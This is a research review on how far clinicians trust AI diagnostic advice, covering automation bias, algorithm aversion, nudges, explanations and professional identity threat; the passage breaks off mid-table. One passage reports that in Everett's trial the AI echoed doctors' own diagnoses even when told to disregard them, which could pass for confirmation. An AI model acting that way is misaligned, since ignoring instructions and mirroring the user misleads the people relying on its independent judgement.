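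Stated trust partly predicts behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The rest must come from other things, such as the case itself, people's confidence in their own answer, and measurement noise.

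Trust and reliance can also change by different amounts after an AI system makes a mistake. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance does not consistently fall by a matching amount. Only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then tracked what they did. Reliance fell less than trust in that study, but a single study is weak evidence for a general rule.

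Higher accuracy does not show that people are judging AI advice well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode only about 40% of the wrong advice whether or not they saw explanations, and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. Anything that makes people agree more often with an AI that is usually right will tend to raise their accuracy, but it will also leave them more vulnerable to the AI's errors if it gets worse.

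Few studies of clinicians measure their performance, their attitudes to AI and what they do with its advice together. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes such as trust, 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice, and only five measured all three. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings. Evidence from outside medicine is even further from professional work, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers.

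The gaps matter because the same disappointing result can require different remedies. If doctors do no better with an accurate AI than without it, they may be rejecting its good advice and need reasons to trust it more. Or they may be accepting its good and bad advice alike, so that the gains and losses cancel out, and more trust would not solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording attitudes and actions, along with the accuracy of the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. Researchers need all three accuracy measurements to tell whether the AI helped the clinician and whether the clinician improved on the AI alone.

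## Do clinicians trust AI too much or too little, and what corrects it?

Clinicians trust AI both too much and too little, sometimes within the same half hour. In controlled trials, doctors reject correct AI advice that would have fixed their errors, and abandon right answers when an AI system offers wrong ones. Several of the remedies that researchers have tested change how often doctors follow AI advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

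### Ignoring good advice

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this pattern in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

According to Medical Economics, roughly three quarters of studies on aversion to AI have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The evidence within medicine is more mixed. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, ten of which examined whether expertise affects how far clinicians follow AI. In five, experts followed it less often than less experienced colleagues did, and the other five found no clear relationship. Experts who follow AI less often are not necessarily averse to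 it, since they probably make fewer mistakes for it to correct.

A trial from late 2023 seemed to show doctors failing to benefit from very good AI advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

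The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

Some doctors may have seen the right answers and dismissed them, but the scores don show whether they did, because a doctor who asked a poor question may have got little worth following. Goh and colleagues had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the doctors had to write theirs during the session. Of the 50 doctors, 14 had used such a model once or never. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4 because it gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a machine can do at length without running short of time.

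### What newer trials have found

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused Goh's six cases and scoring but changed how doctors worked with the model. The 70 doctors pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 that already had detailed instructions, so they did not need to be good at writing prompts. The model listed possible diagnoses, compared its reasoning with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% with the AI when they went first, and 85% when the AI went first.

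GPT-4 alone scored about as well as it had in Goh's trial, so a better model is unlikely to explain the improvement. The new way of working probably explains much of it. Familiarity with generative AI may also have helped, since 39% of the doctors in Everett's study used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's.

A trial in Pakistan found a much larger gain. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that doctors who could consult a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources. All 58 doctors had training in AI before the trial, so it couldn't measure how much of the benefit came from that training.

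In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They could change their answers after seeing those of an AI system called CORA, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In all four trials, doctors with AI scored higher than doctors without it and lower than the AI alone:

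| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | about 88% |

Only the first two rows are based on the same cases, and Goh's figures are medians while the rest are averages. Chance could explain both the small gain from AI in Goh's trial and the gap between the AI and the doctors who used it in Everett's.

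In Chanda's counts, there were 171 decisions in which the doctor was wrong at first and the AI, CORA, was right. The doctor switched to the right answer in 110 of them, so too little trust left 61 errors uncorrected. In another 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of those, so too much trust created 17 new errors. If the doctors had followed CORA every time, they would have got 36 more decisions right.

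By that count, these doctors trusted CORA too little. But a hospital might not weigh the two kinds of error equally, because the 61 uncorrected errors would have happened without any AI, while the 17 new ones happened because a doctor consulted it.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the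 trial's registration on MedPath, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible values) from 8.3 to 19.7.

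That average understates the damage each error did because it includes the three sound cases. If the planted errors did not affect those cases, scores on the other three must have dropped by about 28 points.

However, the trial cannot show that doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice. The comparison group received correct recommendations for every case, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

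In an American experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians in 13 states vignettes with chest X-rays and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing the patient's acute respiratory failure. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own and 75.9% with predictions from a standard AI model. With predictions from a systematically biased model, they were right 61.7% of the time, about 11 points lower than without AI.

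These clinicians saw only a handful of cases, so they had little chance to learn the pattern in the model's errors. Two thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

### Would a colleague's mistake mislead doctors as much?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the conclusion that Qazi and colleagues drew from their trial, arguing that wrong information of any kind misleads doctors. The scores might have fallen just as far if a senior colleague had suggested the same wrong diagnoses. In that case, the trial would have measured how doctors respond to wrong suggestions in general, and "automation bias" would be the wrong term for the effect.

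To test whether doctors follow flawed advice because it comes from a machine, researchers could give every doctor the same flawed recommendations, but tell half of them that the text came from ChatGPT and the other half that it came from an experienced colleague. If the ChatGPT group did worse, that would suggest the doctors trusted the advice more because of the machine label, whereas equally poor results in both groups would mean the label was not the cause.

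The colleague's errors might also do more harm. Jackson et al. found two studies in which clinicians accepted advice more often when they thought it came from another human.

Changing only the label on the advice would not test the effect of how it is worded. ChatGPT writes fluently and often sounds certain, while a colleague who is unsure may hesitate or say so. To test whether this difference matters, another group would need to receive wrong advice that real doctors had written in their own words.

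The objection seems right about what the trial can prove, but it matters less for patients, because a doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis may harm the patient wherever she got it. A flaw in a widely used model can also reach thousands of doctors at once, whereas a colleague's mistaken belief reaches the few doctors who ask him, and over the years they may learn what he tends to get wrong.

The best remedy depends on whether doctors defer to machines in particular or can be misled by any confident suggestion. If they defer to machines, teaching them about the failings of AI should help. If any suggestion can mislead them, they need more general habits, such as writing down their own diagnosis before hearing anyone else's. The doctors in the trial lost 14 points despite 20 hours of training about AI, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but this is weak evidence because untrained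 doctors might have lost more.

### Experience protects doctors only partly

Researchers have studied expertise more than any other factor. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 34 looked at expertise, 19 at explanations of the AI's reasoning, 13 at whether its advice was right, and 11 at clinicians' prior attitudes to AI. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two.

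Experts also seem better at resisting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, accuracy was 79.7% among inexperienced radiologists and 82.3% among very experienced ones. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 45.5% respectively, so even the very experienced radiologists rated most of those mammograms incorrectly.

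Trainees show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study, found that residents in breast imaging chose the right next step for the patient 84.0% of the time when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when it was deliberately made wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among early-stage residents and stayed stable among advanced ones.

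Less experienced people may not notice whether AI has made their judgments better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

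In two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with negative views of AI agreed with it less often. None of the studies tested whether clinicians' prior attitudes affect how well they perform with AI. A hospital that makes its staff feel more positive about AI can therefore expect them to follow it more, but has no evidence that they will make better decisions.

### Nudges and confidence signals

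*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw a nudge, a cue meant to steer people's behaviour while leaving them free to choose.

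The nudge showed doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it can be wrong, and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three AI models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour, according to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

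Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be anywhere from very small to about as large as the loss that planted errors caused in the earlier trial.

It is unclear why the nudge worked. The accuracy figure may have made doctors more careful in general. But the traffic light also showed them which recommendations other AI models had flagged as doubtful, effectively giving them a second opinion. If that produced the gain, the doctors did better because they had better information, not because they had become better judges of AI.

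This kind of second opinion probably works best on errors that researchers planted in the recommendations, because there was no particular reason for the three models to agree with them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake, models trained on similar material may make the same one and turn the light green. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's real mistakes and show some doctors only the accuracy figure.

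There is little other evidence from medicine on confidence displays, and Jackson and colleagues found two studies. In one, showing how certain the AI was improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the certainty shown was high. In the other, when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. A confidence figure is useful only if the system is right about as often as the figure implies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research showing that the confidence figures of modern neural networks are often inaccurate, with many high-confidence predictions wrong.

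### Explanations and citations

Explanations have not reliably improved clinicians' performance with AI, even though seeing the AI's reasoning should help a doctor find the flaw in it. Of the 13 studies Jackson and colleagues found that measured this effect, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations raised accuracy with the biased model from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

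The way an AI explains its diagnosis may affect how accurate clinicians are. In a 2026 experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as the top item in a list of five with a short justification for each, or with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The other two forms produced smaller gains that could be due to chance.

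Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about 30% of the time. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did not make them any better at rejecting mistakes. The list of five diagnoses was clearly harmful, because radiologists who saw it followed GPT-4's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. This may be because a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses.

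GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%) or a list (65% for the top item), so some of the radiologists' gain must come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But it had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

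Citations can lead doctors to accept an AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to judge whether each passage cited by the AI system CORA supported its answer. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases where they thought a citation supported it, and in 34.0% where they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in only 34.8% of cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, compared with 92.0% where they thought none did.

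This finding rests on only 48 decisions in which CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, and the researchers did not control which citations looked supportive. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The danger is still plausible, because a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and a busy doctor may not notice. Tools like OpenEvidence are appealing partly because their answers draw on published research, so this weakness could affect many clinicians.

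### Less directive advice

Another idea is to make doctors think by giving them options to choose from. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians, who chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis. A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice in advance. The AI's advice was poor in many of these cases. Some doctors saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw options to avoid.

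Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who saw options to consider and 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. The difference between 56.3% and 42.9% was statistically significant. If doctors had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

The doctors managed this partly by adjusting bad advice. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, for example one with a little more or less fluid, and these treatments were optimal far more often than those further from the recommendation. But skill at spotting poor advice does not fully explain the result, because the doctors chose the AI's exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% unaided, and the increase was about the same for good and poor recommendations.

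One doctor wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", as if someone were watching. Others found it frustrating to get several conflicting options. A single suggestion may let doctors focus more on the patient because they spend less effort working out what the AI means. Even so, doctors who had the recommendation did not do significantly better than doctors without AI, who chose optimally 47.1% of the time.

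### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

People tend to give too much weight to the first answer they see, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A simple remedy would be to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study by Orson Xu and colleagues that supports this. Nearly 800 people, including members of the public and primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the tool gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, but they deferred to it more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

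Everett's trial seems to point the other way. The 27 doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and the 43 who answered before consulting it averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

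Both findings make sense if seeing the AI's advice first makes doctors defer to it more. Everett's AI was usually right and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so deferring to it mostly helped. The same deference would lower scores if the AI were often wrong. The best order therefore depends on how reliable the AI is for the kind of case at hand, which a hospital would have to measure.

Letting the doctor go first also has a drawback: the AI can anchor on the doctor's answer. In Everett's trial, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI sometimes followed the doctor's answer even when instructed to disregard it. A doctor who is wrong could mistake this agreement for confirmation.

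Software could prevent this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and then showing both. Neither answer would then depend on the other. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement. Even with the echo, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after doctors consulted the AI.

### From written cases to real patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, which give the doctor facts that she would normally have to find by questioning and examining the patient. Written cases may also make language models look better than they are, because the models are trained on text that includes many similar cases. And a doctor in an experiment has no real patient at risk and no others waiting, so she may check AI advice more or less carefully than she would at work.

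The error rates are artificial too. Half the recommendations in Qazi's flawed set were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. If an AI tool was wrong in only one case in 20 and lowered doctors' scores by the same 28 points each time, the average loss would be 1.4 points. The tool's help with the other 19 cases could easily outweigh that. But the loss per error might be larger than 28 points, because doctors who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

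The models in these trials are also out of date. They include GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and, in Chanda's study, the open model Llama 4 Scout. M3 Global Research reports that even o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, outperformed physicians at diagnosis across a range of cases, some drawn from the charts of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. As models improve, doctors who ignore them will miss more correct diagnoses, and the models' remaining errors may be harder to catch.

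A large trial with real patients suggests that too little trust can be a problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), studied 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half of them, chosen at random, had a language model in their record system that warned them of possible mistakes. Experts reviewed the model's advice in 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged about 92% of it safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

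The AI made no clear difference to patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the AI, but that difference could also be due to chance. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even perfect use of the alerts could have lowered the failure rate only slightly.

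Distrust may not be the main reason the clinical officers left so much good advice unused. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials in real care, found that decision support tools with neutral or mixed results often delivered their advice as alerts that interrupted clinicians and required a response. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, so a clinical officer with a full waiting room could trust an alert but not have time to act on all of it.

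## Does AI threaten professional identity, and does that threat reduce use?

Clinicians may also leave good advice unused because taking it makes them feel less like experts. Professionals who see AI as a threat to their identity say they are less willing to use it. But most practising clinicians report only mild threat, and their opinion of AI's usefulness predicts their willingness much better than threat does. Researchers have not yet shown that the threat makes clinicians use AI less.

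### Threats to recognition and to capabilities

*Identity threat* is the belief that AI would undermine a person's sense of who they are at work. In *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) divided threats to professional identity into two kinds. A threat to *recognition* concerns a doctor's standing as an expert. A threat to *capabilities* concerns the work itself, including autonomy, influence over decisions and the ability to care for patients. They also measured *self-threat*, which concerns a person's self-worth and sense of being unique, whatever their job.

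A radiologist could feel that AI threatens her control over her work but not her professional standing, or the reverse. If software decides which scans she reads first, she has lost some control, but her colleagues may respect her as much as before. She may lose standing if patients start asking about the AI's reading of their scans, even though she still makes every decision.

Between 2017 and 2019, Jussupow and colleagues asked 164 medical students and 42 physicians to read about Sherlock, an imaginary system that resembled IBM's Watson. Sherlock ranked the treatment options for each patient, and its recommendations were 90% in line with the decisions of renowned tumour boards, which are panels of cancer specialists. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as these:

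| What the statements measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Threat to recognition | "I fear that when using the system, physicians may lose their expert status"; physicians "may have a lower professional status" |
| Threat to capabilities | Physicians "may have less control over patient medical decisions"; physicians "are less able to treat their patients well" |
| Self-threat | "Using Sherlock undermines my sense of self-worth"; "Using Sherlock makes me feel less competent" |
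| Resistance to AI | "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions" |

People who felt more threatened resisted Sherlock more. The correlation with resistance was 0.53 for threats to capabilities, 0.49 for self-threat and 0.38 for threats to recognition. The abstract describes the link with self-threat as negative, but the results table lists it as positive. When the researchers analysed threats to capabilities and recognition together, only the threat to capabilities still predicted resistance. The threat to recognition was more closely related to how people felt about themselves.

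Threats to capabilities were also more strongly linked to resistance among people who expected such systems soon. This makes sense, because a doctor who expects to work with Sherlock next year has reason to think about who will order the tests.

Part of the link between capabilities and resistance arises because the statements used to measure them mean nearly the same thing. Someone who fears that Sherlock will reduce doctors' control over medical decisions is very likely to say that she doesn't want it to change how she makes them.

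The scale also counts some worries about patients as threats to identity. A doctor who thinks Sherlock would make her treat patients less well could object to it even if she didn't care about her own position. That objection would have been fair in the case of Watson for Oncology, which gave poor advice.

### How threatened do professionals feel?

Physicians in Jussupow's survey rated threats to their recognition at 2.38 out of 5 on average and threats to their capabilities at 2.72, both below the neutral score of 3. In a national survey of Italian physicians, *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, 56.4% disagreed that AI threatens their professional role and 31.5% were neutral, leaving about 12% who agreed. Radiology professionals in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* saw AI as an aid that did not threaten their role, because they look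 "at the patient holistically in a way that the AI can't".

Medical students feel more threatened than clinicians do. In Jussupow's survey, students' average scores were 3.05 for threat to recognition and 3.25 for threat to capabilities. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany, with a fairly large gap of 0.69 standard deviations. Both groups expected almost exactly the same practical benefits from AI, such as quicker diagnoses and better follow-up care, so different views of what AI can do are unlikely to explain the gap.

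Jussupow and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors believe they have skills that no system can replace, while students have yet to develop such skills. Students also have more at stake, since they must now choose a specialty that they will practice for decades. Neither study followed people over time, so it is unclear whether the threat fades with experience or whether today's students will still feel it later in their careers.

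Across both groups, Moldt and colleagues found an average threat score of 3.13 out of 5, slightly above neutral. But one of the six statements, that doctors will have to keep updating their skills because of AI, is one that someone enthusiastic about AI could also accept. It drew the most agreement, at 3.93. Without it, the average is 2.97, just below neutral.

Professions also differ in what they find threatening. In a survey of 325 clinicians in South Carolina, *Potentially Helpful, Potentially Harmful*, physicians stressed diagnostic accuracy, autonomy and legal risk. Nurses wrote about their relationships with patients and fear of disciplinary action, while physician assistants wrote about checking AI's output and meeting their supervisors' expectations. Some radiation oncology staff feared becoming "AI babysitters", according to *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026). A questionnaire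 about physicians' place in the hospital hierarchy could miss many of these concerns.

Some doctors think AI strengthens their role. In *AI and Healthcare*, Lungu (2025) interviewed 14 people and found that doctors saw AI as enhancing their professional identity, probably because that identity was already strong. In Jussupow's survey, one participant expected AI to provide "a second opinion" that would make doctors more secure in their diagnoses. Another thought it would free up time for more personal care.

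Hopes like these do not seem to reduce the fears. Jussupow and colleagues also asked the students about positive effects on their profession, using statements that mirrored the threats. Students who expected more of these benefits resisted Sherlock less, but their expectations had no clear relation to self-threat. A student can expect AI to give her more time with patients and also to make being a doctor less special.

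Whether doctors see AI as a threat may also depend on who controls it. Most American doctors now use AI, yet nearly half strongly oppose patients using it to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. They may worry that patients will misread the answers, which is a good reason to object. They may also see a threat to their position as experts, because patients who use AI alone bypass the doctor, whereas a tool that helps a doctor read a scan supports that position.

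### Threat compared with usefulness

Much of the research on whether people adopt new tools at work uses the *technology acceptance model*, which Fred Davis introduced in 1989. In this model, people intend to use a technology mainly because they think it is useful, meaning it will help them do their job better, and easy to use. That intention then leads to use. Later versions add social influence, such as encouragement from colleagues and supervisors. They also allow for indirect effects. For example, a supervisor's praise may make a tool seem more useful, which makes people more willing to use it.

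The model does not include identity, so it implies that a therapist who finds AI useful and easy to use will want to use it, even if it does the part of her job that she is proudest of. Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, tested whether adding identity threat to the model improves its predictions. Between March and July 2025, they surveyed 201 psychology professionals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), more than half of them trainees. They asked about generative AI such as ChatGPT, including whether respondents would intend to use it in clinical work if they had access and permission.

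Perceived usefulness had a standardised coefficient of 0.67 to 0.69 on intention, depending on the model version. The coefficients were −0.20 for threats to capabilities and −0.16 for self-threat.

A *standardised coefficient* expresses a relationship in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If two psychologists give the same answers about usefulness, ease of use and social influence, but one feels more threatened about their capabilities by one standard deviation, the model predicts that the more threatened one will score 0.20 standard deviations lower on intention. That is about a quarter of a point on the survey's five-point scale. A one-standard-deviation difference in perceived usefulness would come with a difference of about 0.85 points in intention.

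Identity threat adds little to the model's predictions. Usefulness, ease of use and social influence explained 78.3% of the variation in intention to use AI, and adding either kind of threat raised this to 78.7%. Pye and colleagues conclude that identity threat is not the main barrier.

Pye and colleagues also ran a combined model with both kinds of threat. The coefficient was −0.16 for threats to capabilities (95% CI −0.35 to 0.03) and −0.06 for self-threat (95% CI −0.22 to 0.10). Both intervals include zero, so neither threat reliably predicted intention by itself. Threat may still matter, because people who reported one kind usually reported the other, and the model could not separate their effects. They suggest treating the two as a single concern until better questionnaires exist.

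Usefulness's lead is partly exaggerated, because the questions about usefulness and intention measured nearly the same thing. A psychologist who says AI would improve her clinical work has nearly said she would use it. Still, studies elsewhere had similar results. *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* found that expected performance was the strongest predictor of intention in every professional group of health workers it studied in Saudi Arabia. Perceived risk did not predict intention in any group, though risk is a broader idea than identity threat.

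Of the 146 NHS psychologists who gave reasons for not using AI in clinical work, 70 named ethical concerns, mostly about confidentiality. Threats to professional identity and lack of trust came next, with 36 each. Another 31 mentioned practical or organisational obstacles, such as NHS rules and lack of access.

### Explanations, signatures and unrequested help

Researchers have also run experiments to test whether changing one feature of an AI system makes people feel more threatened. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) used an imaginary system that estimated a patient's risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours. Their 292 participants were nearly all German medical students.

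The researchers randomly varied three features of the system, creating eight versions. The system either listed the patient data behind its risk score or gave no explanation. It either recommended specific steps, with a link to the treatment guideline, or made only a general call for prevention. It also either required the user to sign to confirm the prediction and the planned measures or required no signature.

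Explanations raised trust by about half a point on a five-point scale, but made no overall difference to identity threat. Ackerhans and colleagues argue that this is because explanations reduce the threat by building trust but also increase it directly, perhaps by showing how capable the system is. The evidence for the direct increase is weak, since it was statistically significant in one of their analyses but not in another.

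Specific recommendations also raised trust and had no clear effect on threat. The signature left trust unchanged but raised threat by about a third of a point in the main analysis. The simple correlation implies a smaller difference of about 0.17 points. Average threat was low, at 1.9 out of 5.

The signature could plausibly have this effect because it ties a doctor's name to a prediction she did not make and gives managers a record of what she approved. Hospitals may want a signature to ensure that a person has reviewed the AI's output, but this experiment suggests that requiring one could leave some doctors feeling they have less control over the decision.

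Explanations may still matter for trust. Moldt and colleagues gave another 68 clinicians one of three imaginary cases, set in intensive care, an emergency department or a cancer clinic. In all three, clinicians leaned towards refusing AI advice they could not understand. They leaned against putting trust ahead of explanation, even when time was short.

Hospital alerts have another feature that could make them threatening, which is that nobody asked for them. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested the effect of unrequested help on 761 American workers in many occupations. Each imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions they asked for help, and in others the helper offered it unprompted. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence",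 with higher scores meaning more self-threat:

| Helper | Worker asked for help | Helper offered unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Workers found help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, whether it came from ChatGPT or a colleague, but the increase was three times as large with the colleague. ChatGPT was more threatening than the colleague only when the worker had asked for help. Harari and Amir think this is because colleagues exchange favours, so asking one for help feels like part of a normal relationship, whereas nobody can return a favour to ChatGPT.

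People were also less willing to accept unrequested help from ChatGPT. In a second experiment, with 571 workers and an AI assistant inside PowerPoint, workers found unrequested help more threatening than help they had requested. Whether the assistant asked permission first or simply produced a draft made no difference.

These workers included delivery drivers and librarians, and a slide presentation is probably less central to most people's identity than diagnosis is to a doctor's. Unrequested help might therefore threaten doctors more, or it might threaten them less because they see alerts every day and may not take them personally.

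### What colleagues and patients think of doctors who use AI

A doctor who is confident in her own competence may still worry that others will doubt it. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using AI lowers a doctor's reputation among colleagues. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, read about a doctor who assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended a new drug. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to read a version in which the doctor used no generative AI, used it as the main aid to the decision, or used it only to verify the decision.

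| Rating of the doctor | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (out of 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's healthcare experience (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

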